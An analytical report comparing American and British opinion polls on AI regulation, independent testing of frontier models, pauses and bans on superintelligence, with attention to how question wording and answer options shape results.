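Campaigners often cite polls about AI in general, deepfakes or chatbots as evidence of support for regulating frontier models. Public Citizen's round-up, for example, uses one heading, "specific AI regulations", for the poll on government approval of advanced models, a poll in which 87% wanted political ads to disclose AI-generated content, and a survey of parents in which 86% wanted chatbots to warn minors about violent or harmful material.

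| What the question covers | Proposal | Survey | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | Safety tests by companies before release | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 71% |
| Frontier models | Independent review before deployment | Verasight, June 2026 | 89% |
| Frontier models | Establishing the federal testing office in law | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 64% |
| AI in general | More regulation | Navigator Research, October 2026 | 66% |
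| AI in general | Keeping safety rules even if development slows | Gallup, 2025 | 80% |
| AI in general | Federal power to block a risky system | Verasight, June 2026 | 80% |
| AI in general | Blocking state regulation | Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | 19% |
| AI that makes decisions about people | Government test before use | Program for Public Consultation, 2025 | 79% |
| Deepfakes | Ban in political campaign ads | Program for Public Consultation, 2025 | 80% |
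| Chatbots | Legally required warnings for minors | Echelon Insights, February 2026 (parents only) | 86% |

The rules in the table would affect different people. A ban on deepfakes in campaign ads mostly restricts politicians and their consultants, and a warning for minors changes one feature of a product. A mandatory review could delay a new frontier model and any benefits it would bring by months, or prevent its release. It would be reasonable to support the first two and oppose the third. Poll results on deepfakes also depend on the options offered. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 38% wanted to ban AI-generated images and audio from political ads, 45% preferred disclosure and 11% wanted no federal regulation.

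Majorities also support testing when the question is about the most powerful systems, so supporters of frontier-model rules do not need to rely on these numbers. But the evidence for this is narrower than the long lists of polls make it appear, and much of it comes from one campaign group.

### Whom do people trust?

Navigator asked people to pick the three groups they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside the government and the AI industry came first with 48%, which is not an especially strong endorsement given that people had three choices. A new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration got 33%, while AI companies and an international organisation got 21% each. Another 17% trusted none of the listed groups.

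When the choice is only between government and companies, more Americans want the government to decide on AI safety. The AI Policy Institute found that 62% favoured safety standards led by the government and 24% favoured standards led by companies. In Verasight's survey, 49% said the government should generally have the final say in disputes over safety, 16% said the companies and 35% were not sure. Only 9% thought the rules that AI companies had proposed for their own industry were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies.

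Many people nonetheless expect companies to take responsibility. In the May Fox News poll, 54% of voters said the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility for addressing AI regulation, compared with 51% for the federal government and 39% for state governments. This does not necessarily mean that voters trust the companies. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reported that nearly three in four Americans thought technology firms were doing too little to prevent harm.

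Americans do not have much confidence in the government either. In a May CBS News poll, 47% said U.S. government policy would "probably not" make sure that AI was used in appropriate ways, and 20% said "certainly not". If CBS and Quinnipiac measured the same public, at least 41% of Americans both think the government is doing too little to regulate AI and doubt that its policy will work.

These findings are consistent, because Quinnipiac asked whether the government was doing enough, while CBS asked people to predict whether it would succeed. Someone who thinks Congress has neglected AI has reason to answer both questions pessimistically. People can also distrust the government and still want it to regulate AI. Steven Kull, who directs the University of Maryland programme, concluded that the public was wary of government regulation but "more wary of the unconstrained development and use of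 AI".

Part of the doubt is about who is in power. In the CBS poll, 80% of Democrats but only 47% of Republicans expected government policy to fall short. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI, a change that fits Trump's return to office. Yet Democrats are also more likely to say the government has done too little, so they seem to object to how this administration handles AI rather than to regulation itself.

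A third of Republicans said the Trump administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters in early October. Among all voters polled, 57% said this of the administration and 54% said it of Congress. 商傳媒 reported that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans in the poll supported stricter regulation.

Independent testing appeals to people who want rules but trust neither politicians nor companies. The government would still have to make the tests compulsory, decide who counts as independent and stop the release of models that fail. Verasight's respondents supported both outside review and a federal power to block risky systems, so most do not appear to see experts as a replacement for government. None of these surveys asked who should choose the experts or pay them.

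## What does the British public want from AI regulation?

Most people in Britain want laws on AI, and the share who do has probably grown since 2022. The best evidence of this is two surveys by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches how data and AI affect society, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. In 2022, 62% said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI. Two years later, 72% said so.

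### The 2022 and 2024 surveys

Both surveys used probability panels. Kantar surveyed 4,010 adults in England, Scotland and Wales in November and December 2022 for the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023). OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after the fieldwork began, so the results describe opinion before chatbots became widely known. The National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) ran the later survey between 25 October and 24 November 2024. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), NatCen invited 5,650 members of its own panel and 3,513 (62%) took part. By then, 61% of the public had heard of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and 40% had used them.

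A ten-point rise is too large to be due to chance. If both surveys had used simple random samples, the margin of error on the difference would be about 2.1 points, and even a design effect of 2 would raise it only to 3. But the surveys differed in ways the margin of error doesn't cover. They used different panels, Kantar's and NatCen's, and the 2024 survey added Northern Ireland and asked about eight uses of AI instead of 17. Northern Ireland has about 3% of the UK's population, so including it can't have moved the total by more than a point. The effect of changing panels is harder to judge, and the researchers call such comparisons "indicative of trends" rather than conclusive.

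Respondents could tick as many answers as they liked, and the share who wanted a clear way to appeal against an AI decision also rose, from 59% to 65%. Part of the increase for laws may therefore come from people ticking more boxes in general. Still, the share choosing laws rose by four points more than the share choosing appeals. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) also reports that concern grew about all six uses of AI that appeared in both surveys. For software that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits, it rose from 44% to 59%.

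### What "comfort" does and does not measure

The 2024 survey asked people what would make them more comfortable with the use of AI technologies and listed eight possible answers. Of those surveyed, 72% chose laws and regulations that would ban some uses of technology and guide how people use AI in general. That could mean a ban on facial recognition in shops, a labelling rule for chatbots or a licence for frontier models. Respondents did not have to accept slower innovation or any other drawback in return.

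Feeling more comfortable is also different from supporting a law. The remaining 28% are not necessarily opponents of regulation. Some may have left the box empty because they were happy with AI as it was, and others because no law would reassure them. A person can also tick the box without caring much whether Parliament acts.

The 2024 survey also asked how important it was for the government or independent regulators, and not just private companies, to have certain powers over AI. The power to stop the use of a product that poses a risk of serious harm was important to 88% of respondents. The other powers were monitoring risks, setting safety standards and obtaining safety information from developers. The last of these matters most for frontier models, because their developers hold much of the evidence about what the models can do.

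When asked who should be most responsible for the safe use of AI, as many people chose the companies developing it as chose an independent regulator (58% each), and many evidently chose both. Adults under 45 were more likely to choose companies, and those over 55 were more likely to choose a regulator. Half the public felt that current decisions about AI did not represent their views and values, while 27% felt that they did.

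### Agreement between left and right

The 2025 edition of NatCen's long-running *British Social Attitudes* series has a chapter on politics and AI, in which Sippy, Margetts, Modhvadia and colleagues (2025) compare the most left-wing third of respondents with the most right-wing third. They used data from the 2024 survey, so the chapter explains the 72% figure but does not independently confirm it.

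Among people on the left, 76% said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable, compared with 70% on the right. The gap was larger between the most libertarian third (77%) and the most authoritarian third (67%). The libertarian-authoritarian scale measures social attitudes, on matters such as censorship and criminal sentences, and is a poor guide to whether people want a smaller state.

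People on the right were somewhat less likely to choose laws, even after Sippy and colleagues controlled for age, education, income, ethnicity and digital skills. The chapter's summary therefore slightly overstates the agreement when it describes support as "equally high" on left and right. Income and digital skills were more closely related to the answers than politics was.

Most people on both the left and the right want rules for AI, even though the two groups view the technology differently. People on the right had a more favourable view of nearly every use in the survey, especially welfare assessments and facial recognition in policing. They also worried less about jobs. For example, 44% were concerned that robotic care assistants would cause job losses, compared with 62% on the left.

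Fewer people, 58% on the left and 55% on the right, chose a government regulator's assurance that an AI system was acceptable. This answer was closer to a system of official approval than the answer about laws was. Some respondents may doubt the regulator's judgement, and others may prefer rules that apply to everyone.

### When regulation means slower development

The Ada Lovelace Institute polled 1,928 UK adults in late 2025, this time only about regulation. Imogen Parker, an associate director there, presented the results in *Great (public) expectations* (2025), an opinion article that argues for stronger rules. In the poll, 89% agreed that companies should not roll out AI products until they are proved safe, "even if this slows things down". The poll also found that 89% said independent regulation was important, 89% supported giving the government or regulators the power to halt the use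 and distribution of harmful AI tools, and 82% supported mandatory safety testing.

The statement about slowing down did mention a drawback, but it set a high standard in return. A product "proved to be safe" sounds desirable, and the statement did not specify what would count as proof or how a general-purpose model could meet that standard. Some people may also have agreed out of habit, but respondents did not agree with every statement that sounded sensible. Only 38% thought it important to keep up with other countries on AI if that meant lighter rules.

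Opinium surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over for King's College London on 16–22 April 2026 and asked them to choose between two positions on AI regulation. The university's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) reports that 66% said AI companies "should be closely regulated to minimise unintended harm", even if that slowed development and innovation. Another 13% said companies should be free to develop AI as fast as possible to drive innovation, even at the risk of unintended harm, and 21% did not know.

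This is probably the best British polling question on the subject. It is about companies and the development of AI, it has an option for people who are unsure, and it presents each side's benefits together with a drawback. But it doesn't define "closely regulated."

Separate samples of other groups gave similar results. Among people aged 16 to 29, 57% chose close regulation and 22% chose letting companies develop AI freely. University students were more decided, at 63% and 27%. Among 506 senior business decision-makers, 66% chose close regulation, the same share as among the public, and 29% chose free development. These decision-makers seem more decided than the public but no less likely to favour regulation.

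Two of the professors behind the survey drew different conclusions from it. In King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), Elena Simperl says that the public "isn't asking us to slow down on AI" and wants better tools, while Bobby Duffy says people's instinct is to move more carefully. Simperl is right that accepting a slowdown in exchange for regulation is different from asking for one, but Duffy's reading fits the results better. Simperl also says that people want more of these tools, which is hard to reconcile with the 48% who would rather avoid AI-based technologies and the mere 24% who thought AI was positive for humanity.

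### The Diffusion survey

The largest majority for new laws comes from *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026), a report by Daniel Stone, the director of Diffusion. Diffusion is a research group that studies how people think about AI and which political messages persuade them. *The UK AI Compass* says that philanthropy funded the work and that no funder influenced the questions or the findings. Diffusion's web page for the project, *UK AI Compass*, names the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian foundation co-founded by the mining billionaire Andrew Forrest, as its partner. Diffusion has a stake in the subject, since the report advises politicians and campaigners on how to talk about AI regulation, but it publishes its wording alongside the results.

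Diffusion's *What the UK public thinks about AI*, published in June 2026, found that 65% of respondents said AI was advancing too fast. YouGov interviewed 2,911 adults between 27 November and 19 December 2025, with extra interviews among Black and Asian people and voters in closely fought constituencies. The results are weighted to match the UK's adult population, and the published margin of error is 2.7 points.

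Respondents also chose between two statements about regulation. The first, chosen by 85%, was that "we need strong laws to force companies to make AI safe and secure", because voluntary guidelines are not enough. The second, chosen by 10%, was that "we should trust companies to innovate responsibly" and that the government should not stand in the way with more rules. Another 6% were unsure.

The second statement would put off anyone who distrusts technology companies, including people with doubts about new laws. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll, taken at almost the same time, 51% said they did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest. Someone who thinks existing laws are sufficient had no suitable option in the Diffusion question and would probably have been counted in the 85% or the 6%.

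Most of the difference between Diffusion's 85% and King's 66% comes from how many people were unsure. Among respondents with an opinion, support for the stricter option is 89% in the Diffusion survey and 84% in the King's survey.

Support rose from 62% to 72% between the Ada–Turing surveys, which asked the same question both times. Stone describes the 85% as the latest point in a years-long rise that also includes the 89% in the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2025 poll, but the 89% and the 85% come from two other questions, so the figures can't show a trend. If they could, King's 66% from the following April would have to count as a collapse in support.

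Diffusion's other results show that people did not automatically choose the most cautious answer. Among the six policy trade-offs it asked about, opinion was close to evenly divided on digital ID and on sharing NHS patient data with technology companies, with a seven-point gap on patient data.

The wording also affected how divided voters of different parties appeared. According to Diffusion, 63.5% wanted to rein in the power of the American technology billionaires behind AI. Support was 90% among Green voters, 73% among Labour voters, 55% among Reform UK voters and 47% among Conservatives. That 43-point gap is much wider than the six points between left and right in *British Social Attitudes*. The two surveys grouped people differently, one by party and the other by thirds of a political scale, but billionaires are also a more divisive subject than laws.

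### Growing worry in 2026

Several pollsters reported that Britons became more anxious about AI in 2026. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* described a rise in worry in September, after a week of public warnings about the technology's risks. A follow-up in October, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, highlighted concerns about privacy and trust, and reported that half of Britons still used AI every week. That month, Hale (2026) reported in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five Britons said they were not fans of the AI giants.

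There was evidence of growing caution about AI before the September poll, though that poll may still have caught a passing mood. Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 UK adults in June for King's College London and Responsible AI UK, a research programme. Responsible AI UK's *AI: the growing UK pushback* (2026) concluded that people were becoming more cautious about AI. Ipsos (2026) also reported record anxiety in Britain, though about technology in general.

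Many British adults both worry about AI and use it, as many young Americans do. In a December 2025 survey that used a random-sample panel, 75% of adults were concerned about people using AI irresponsibly and 69% used AI tools, according to Verian's *Despite widespread concerns, nearly seven in ten Britons use AI* (2026). So at least 44% were concerned and also used AI. High use is not good evidence that people are satisfied with how companies develop AI or how the government regulates it.

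Polls that measure only worry about AI don't show which rules people want. Someone anxious about privacy may want stronger data protection but have no view on whether a company should test a frontier model before releasing it.

### Labour's promise and the missing bill

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It won, but Parker pointed out that eighteen months later the government had yet to propose a bill. In January 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said Britain would "test and understand AI before we regulate it". In December Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, ruled out a "big all-encompassing bill" and preferred to look for specific areas that needed regulation.

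A bill still looks some way off under Andy Burnham, who has since become prime minister. On 30 November 2026, he called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British law, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

Octavia Field Reid, an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, said in March 2025 that the government's failure to legislate was "in direct contrast to public concerns". The polls support her general point. Every survey that offered a choice between more control of AI companies and more freedom for them found a large majority for control. They give less guidance on what sort of law to pass. Separate rules for policing, welfare and medicine, along the lines Kendall suggested, might satisfy many of the 72% who said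 that laws would make them more comfortable.

Labour's promise was about frontier models, which few British polls have covered, apart from ControlAI's on superintelligence. The closest results concern the government's testing body, now called the AI Security Institute, which was the subject of its 2023 Deltapoll survey. Companies have no general legal duty to submit their models to the institute. In the Diffusion survey, 78% wanted it, or something similar, to have real powers to make AI systems safe. That result and the 82% support for mandatory safety testing suggest that Labour's original promise would be popular, though neither question described the bill or the arguments against it.

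None of these surveys asked whether Britain should wait for an international agreement. A person could reasonably want binding rules but think that rules covering only Britain would achieve little, because most leading developers are American or Chinese. The finding that 38% would accept lighter rules to keep up with other countries does not answer the question, since Burnham's argument is about the order of steps, not competition between countries.

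Public distrust of the government complicates any plan to regulate AI. In the Diffusion survey, 80% had little or no trust in the government's ability to control AI, and 18% had at least some. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll, 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs before the public's when regulating AI. People who fear this have a reason to prefer an independent regulator to one that answers to ministers.

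### Comparing Britain with America

Few British and American poll questions are similar enough to compare. The closest match is on the pace of AI. Diffusion and Pew Research Center both offered the options too fast, about right, too slow and not sure, in slightly different words, and their fieldwork was about two months apart.

| Country and fieldwork | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
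|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, November–December 2025 | 65% | 19% | 2% | 14% |
| United States, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |

The results are almost identical, and the two-point difference in the "too fast" column is smaller than its margin of error of about 3 points. Diffusion used YouGov's opt-in panel and Pew used a probability panel, and this difference in method could hide a small real difference in opinion. But there is no sign that either public is much more worried about the pace than the other.

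Support for regulation is harder to compare. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 80% of Americans put safety rules ahead of faster development, while 66% of British respondents in the King's survey favoured close regulation. This gap does not show that Americans are keener on regulation, because Gallup's wording made the cautious answer easier to give and 21% of the British respondents were unsure. Among those who chose a side, the figures were 90% in America and 84% in Britain. At most, these questions show that large majorities in both countries would accept slower development in exchange for safety rules.

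Some comparisons are less reliable because the questions differed. Diffusion found 69% of Britons more concerned than excited about AI, while Pew's latest figure for Americans is 52%, but only Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited. Similarly, 79% of Americans told Gallup it was important for their country to have more advanced AI than others. That is about double the 38% of Britons who wanted to keep up with other countries, but only the British question mentioned lighter rules as a trade-off.

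King's College London asked Britons five questions about AI's effects that Ipsos had asked 1,085 Americans in January 2026. None was about regulation. Britons were consistently less sure of their views, with between 24% and 33% answering "don't know", compared with 12% to 18% of Americans. Similar shares, 51% of Britons and 55% of Americans, agreed that AI would increase inequality and polarise society. The only large disagreement was about corporate decisions, which 52% of Britons and 36% of Americans expected AI to make less transparent and accountable. This gap is so much larger than the others that it may reflect a difference in wording, and the two questionnaires should be compared before relying on it.

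## How much support is there for a pause or a ban on superhuman AI?

Headlines about AI polls often conflate four proposals: slowing AI development, pausing it until someone shows that it is safe to continue, banning only superintelligence, and ending all AI development, including work on chatbots and medical software.

Majorities in both countries usually support slowing AI development. Most Americans also choose a pause over no regulation, but they prefer strict safety rules when those are also an option. Support for banning superintelligence ranges from 30% to just over 60%, depending largely on which other answers the poll offers. No poll described here found a majority for stopping AI altogether.

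### Slowing down

Most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which reports a poll published on 18 September 2026. Most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though Americans were optimistic about scientific advances. The poll came out six days after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in an essay, and the timing may have affected the answers. But in March, 66% of Americans had already agreed in an Ipsos poll that AI development needed to slow down, according to Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026).

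A May 2025 poll by the news site Axios and Harris mentioned that slower AI development could delay breakthroughs. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% still preferred slow development that would "get it right the first time", while 23% wanted companies to develop AI quickly, even if they made mistakes. The two figures add up to 100%, so they don't show how many people were unsure or wanted something in between. The wording also probably favored slow development, because "get it right the first time" is an attractive phrase and few people would choose an option that mentions mistakes.

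Support for slowing AI development falls short of a majority when respondents can take a middle position. In January 2024, Verasight presented respondents with the arguments that faster development would improve lives and make economies richer, and that slower development would reduce safety risks. Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* (2024) reports that 47% favoured slowing down, 24% favoured speeding up and 29% took neither side. Only about half of those who favoured slowing down (24% of the sample) backed it fully. Still, two-thirds of those who took a side wanted slower development.

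The Sentience Institute, an American research group that studies the moral standing of animals and AI, ran the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey in 2021 and 2023. The policy questions come from a supplement that 1,099 adults answered between May and July 2023 (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, 2025). The respondents came from several commercial panels, and the institute matched them to the census by age, gender, income and other characteristics.

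Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports that 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development, and the same share supported public campaigns to slow it. Only 49% said AI was developing too fast, while 30% thought the pace was fine, 2.5% thought it too slow and 19% were uncertain. At least 22% therefore supported regulation that slows AI without saying it was moving too fast. Some may have cared more about the regulation than the slowing. Others probably agreed out of habit, since 37% said they opposed such regulation when asked whether they opposed it.

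The share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast has probably grown since 2023. Pew Research Center offered similar options in February 2026 and found 63% saying "too quickly", compared with the earlier 49%, while the share who were unsure was about the same in both polls. The polls used different panels and wording, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

Britain has less polling on slowing AI development for its own sake. In a YouGov poll for ControlAI on 18 and 19 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit, 57% supported slowing the increase in AI capabilities and 24% opposed it (ControlAI, *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation*, 2023). That opposition was unusually large for a question about restricting AI. In the same poll, only 8% opposed a global AI watchdog.

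### Pausing until AI is shown to be safe

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey is the most detailed American study of a pause. The institute campaigns for a pause, but it published a long report by its pollster, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette. The report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), covers 2,000 adults who answered online between 29 September and 5 October, some through a text message and some through a panel. The published margin of error of 2.2 points does not account for weighting, so the true margin is larger.

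Respondents read definitions before they gave their views. "Expert-level AI" meant systems that work on their own and match human experts across a wide range of tasks, such as running research projects and treating patients. "Superhuman AI" meant systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance" on virtually all cognitive tasks. Each description included examples and ended by saying that supporters expected benefits and critics warned of risks.

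The descriptions were fairly balanced, except on how quickly superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI. Respondents read that many AI researchers think this could happen within months or even weeks, but not that other researchers expect a slower transition.

People then rated reasons for and against developing each kind of AI, and majorities found both sides persuasive. For superhuman AI, 67% considered solving major scientific challenges a good reason to develop it. Possible human extinction was considered a good reason not to by 66%, and the replacement of human decision-making by 65%. These two risks differ enormously in severity, so the similar scores suggest that many people were expressing general unease rather than weighing each risk separately.

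Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) also reports how respondents rated several approaches to developing advanced AI. It found that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, 12% opposed strong regulation, and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe. About 73% wanted AI regulated like medicines, with extensive testing before release.

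These figures overlap because respondents rated each proposal separately and didn't have to choose between them. At least 37% backed both slow development and an immediate pause. Those two are compatible if the pause comes first, but other combinations are harder to reconcile. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavy regulation, so some must have supported both.

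In the 2023 AIMS survey, 69% supported a six-month pause on AI development, the length that the Future of Life Institute's open letter had proposed that March. An open-ended pause had similar support two years later, which could mean that Americans don't mind how long a pause lasts or that they paid little attention to the length.

The AI Policy Institute polled likely voters on a pause in June 2026, though it used the word "ban". Under its proposal, building AI more powerful than today's would be illegal "for the time being", until research proved that such systems would be safe. Asked to choose between this and no regulation, 63% chose the ban, 17% chose no regulation, and 19% were not sure. Democrats favored the ban by 73% to 11%, and Republicans by 56% to 24%.

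Even more people (82%) agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. This is close to a pause, but it covers only future systems smarter than humans, whereas the proposed halt would have stopped the next frontier model even if it were only slightly better than the last one.

In Britain, the closest result comes from a YouGov poll of 2,344 adults for ControlAI on 16 and 17 January 2025. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that 73% favoured "halting the quick development of superintelligence", which is ambiguous because some people may have wanted the work to stop and others may have wanted it only to slow down. A larger majority, 87%, supported what ControlAI calls a "safety regime for AI development", a form of regulation that someone could support without wanting any pause.

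### Banning superintelligence

In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 64% opposed building superhuman AI under present conditions, but fewer than half of those people wanted a permanent ban.

| When should companies develop it? | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 30% |
| Only once it is proven safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Middle group, which Bryson Gillette calls "ambiguous" | 22% | 16% |
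| Through normal business, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

The share who said "never" almost doubled when the question changed from AI that matches experts to AI that surpasses everyone. So Americans do distinguish between kinds of AI, at least after reading a definition. The figure is 64% both for this result and for the immediate pause, but the two questions are different, and neither result shows that 64% want a ban on superintelligence.

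The institute's president, Max Tegmark, stretched the results further that October, when the institute released its statement against superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* quotes him as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The 95% is everyone except the 5% who wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible. About 11% were content to leave superhuman AI to normal business, and another 16% were in the middle group. Few Americans want a race, but that is a much weaker finding than 95% of the public opposing superintelligence.

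In earlier American polls, the share supporting a ban was about twice the 30% who said "never". In the AIMS supplement, 63% supported banning AI smarter than humans, and 64% supported a global ban on data centres large enough to train it. In an early YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, 63% of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence (PC Gamer, *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*).

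The surveys' different answer options probably explain at least part of the apparent halving of support in two years. The 2025 survey had a separate option for people who want superintelligence delayed until it is safe. Many of those people presumably support a ban when pollsters ask only whether they support or oppose one. On this reading, roughly three in ten Americans oppose superintelligence on any terms, and another third would accept it if someone could prove it safe.

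The AIMS questions were also less specific. Respondents saw a definition of "robots/AIs" that included virtual copies of human brains, but no definition of AI that is smarter than humans. The survey dealt largely with whether machines can have feelings, and support for banning sentient AI was even higher, at 69%. Some people may have pictured a conscious robot when they answered the question about intelligence.

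ControlAI's British polls show the same gap between support for delaying superintelligence and support for preventing it. In October 2023, 74% agreed that public policy should stop AI from "rapidly acquiring superhuman abilities", but only 60% wanted to prevent it from ever acquiring them. In January 2025, 73% favoured halting quick development and 60% supported prohibiting "smarter-than-human" AI. These gaps of 14 and 13 points are good evidence that some Britons object to the speed of development but not to superhuman AI itself.

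The 60% figure in both 2023 and 2025 is weaker evidence that opinion stayed the same, because ControlAI described the proposals differently each time. The 2023 poll also found 60% in favour of an international treaty to ban smarter-than-human AI. Support was higher among people who had voted to leave the European Union (69%) than among those who had voted to remain (60%), so distrust of the EU did not turn people against this kind of agreement.

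Britons were more willing to ban some specific abilities than to ban smarter-than-human AI in general. In 2025, 75% supported prohibiting AI that could break out of its environment, and 63% supported prohibiting AI that could repeatedly improve itself. The first ban was much more popular than the ban on smarter-than-human AI, perhaps because a ban on a particular dangerous ability has a clearer purpose than a limit on intelligence.

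In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 67% of Americans expected superhuman AI to be developed, so at least 31% expected it while opposing its development under present conditions.

### Stopping AI altogether

Pollsters seldom ask directly about ending all AI development. A survey released in July by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) came close by asking about the morality of creating AI. It found that 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of the benefits, and 46.2% disagreed that humanity should not have the power to create it. The university describes opinion as divided, with a slight preference for pursuing the benefits.

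These were moral questions, and a person who thinks it was wrong to create AI might still not want to outlaw the software that hospitals and banks now use. The 17% who said companies should never develop expert-level AI are a better guide to support for a very broad ban. But they were rejecting a particular kind of advanced system, and some presumably do not object to today's chatbots. Together with the CBS News result, this suggests only a minority of Americans want to stop AI altogether.

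The evidence for Britain is more limited. In the King's College London survey, 48% said they would rather avoid AI-based technologies, but that is very different from wanting the government to ban them.

### What respondents were not told

In the AI Policy Institute's question, "for the time being" could have meant six months or thirty years. Respondents were not told who would decide whether the research was good enough, or who would inspect data centres and punish companies that broke the law. "Proven safe" in the Future of Life Institute's survey is similarly vague. An easily satisfied regulator could end a pause in weeks, while one that demanded certainty might never end it.

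Most of the institute's support-or-oppose questions about policies included opponents' objections, such as slower innovation or too much government control, but its questions about the halt did not. Respondents might have answered differently after reading that a halt could delay new medicines or lower the value of pension funds that hold technology shares. The Future of Life Institute's respondents did consider the benefits of superhuman AI, and 64% still opposed building it for now, but they were not told how long they might have to wait for benefits such as cures for disease.

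Some people would support a halt that bound both the United States and China but oppose one that bound only American companies. President Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage, as Ortutay and Sanders report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The AI Policy Institute did not say whether other countries would join its proposed halt. That omission could matter a good deal, since 59% in the Future of Life Institute's survey thought competition with other countries was a good reason to develop superhuman AI.

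The AI Policy Institute did raise China in a question about a milder proposal, shared safety standards with other countries. Respondents read that such agreements could slow progress "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions". Overall, 55% supported the proposal and 26% opposed it, compared with 49% and 33% among Republicans. In the same survey, 71% supported a bill requiring companies to test their most powerful models, after reading a different set of objections. The difference in support can't all be due to China, because the objections to shared standards also mentioned foreign influence over American companies. But if a warning about China can reduce support for shared standards, it would probably reduce support for an American pause too.

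### Does support fall as the proposal gets stronger?

The safest way to judge this is to compare proposals within the same survey.

| Survey | Slowdown | Pause | Ban on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, United States, 2023 | 71% | 69% | 63% |
| Future of Life Institute, United States, 2025 | 73% | 64% | 30% |
| ControlAI, Britain, 2023 | 57% | – | 60% |
| ControlAI, Britain, 2025 | 73% | – | 60% |

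In three of the four surveys, support falls as the proposal gets stronger. The exception is ControlAI's first poll, in which slowing the growth of AI capabilities was slightly less popular than preventing superintelligence. This may be because a slowdown would affect tools people already use, while nobody has superintelligence yet.

Two questions in the AI Policy Institute's June survey allow a cleaner comparison because both offered the same "no regulation" option. Against that option, 78% chose mandatory safety standards and 63% chose the temporary halt. The stronger proposal had 15 points less support but still had a comfortable majority.

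The result was very different when the institute asked people to choose between the standards and the halt. Only 21% chose the halt, while 66% chose the standards and 13% were not sure. Democrats were slightly more likely to choose the halt (26%) than Republicans (18%), but large majorities of both preferred the standards. The AI Policy Institute says the earlier 63% looks more like a rejection of unregulated AI than a call for prohibition.

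The institute found the same pattern with data centres. Given a choice between a local ban on new data centres and data centres with no AI rules, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was data centres with safety rules and help for displaced workers, support for the same ban fell to 38%, and 47% preferred to allow them.

These results weaken the claim that most Americans want a pause. They also show little support for leaving AI companies alone, since just 8% chose no regulation over mandatory standards. Supporters of standards and supporters of a halt may disagree less than the choice suggests, because at least 48% of the voters surveyed both preferred standards to a halt and agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can control it.

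The standards offered to respondents would have required companies to prevent their models from evading human control. Respondents could reasonably infer that companies know how to do this. If companies don't, a government that strictly enforced the rule would have to keep new models off the market until they learned how, so respondents who chose standards to avoid a halt could get a halt anyway.

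## How much do the answers depend on the wording?

Changing a question about AI can move support for a proposal by a few percentage points or by more than 40. In the few direct tests, putting an argument before a question made little difference. The answers people could choose from mattered much more. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, 63% chose a temporary halt to more powerful AI when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% did when the alternative was mandatory safety standards.

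A wording effect is a change in people's answers caused by a question's phrasing, order or introduction rather than by their views on the subject. The best way to measure one is to split a sample at random and give each group a different version of the question. The groups differ only by chance, so a large gap between their answers must come from the wording. Few pollsters have done this with questions about AI policy, so most of the evidence comes from comparing separate polls, which also differ in their dates and samples.

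### The six-month pause

In 2023, several pollsters asked Americans about the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute's open letter had proposed that March. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults about it on 3 April. Respondents first read that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov then asked whether they would support or oppose one "on some kinds of AI development". Of the respondents, 41% strongly supported a pause, 28% supported it less strongly, 13% opposed it and 18% were not sure.

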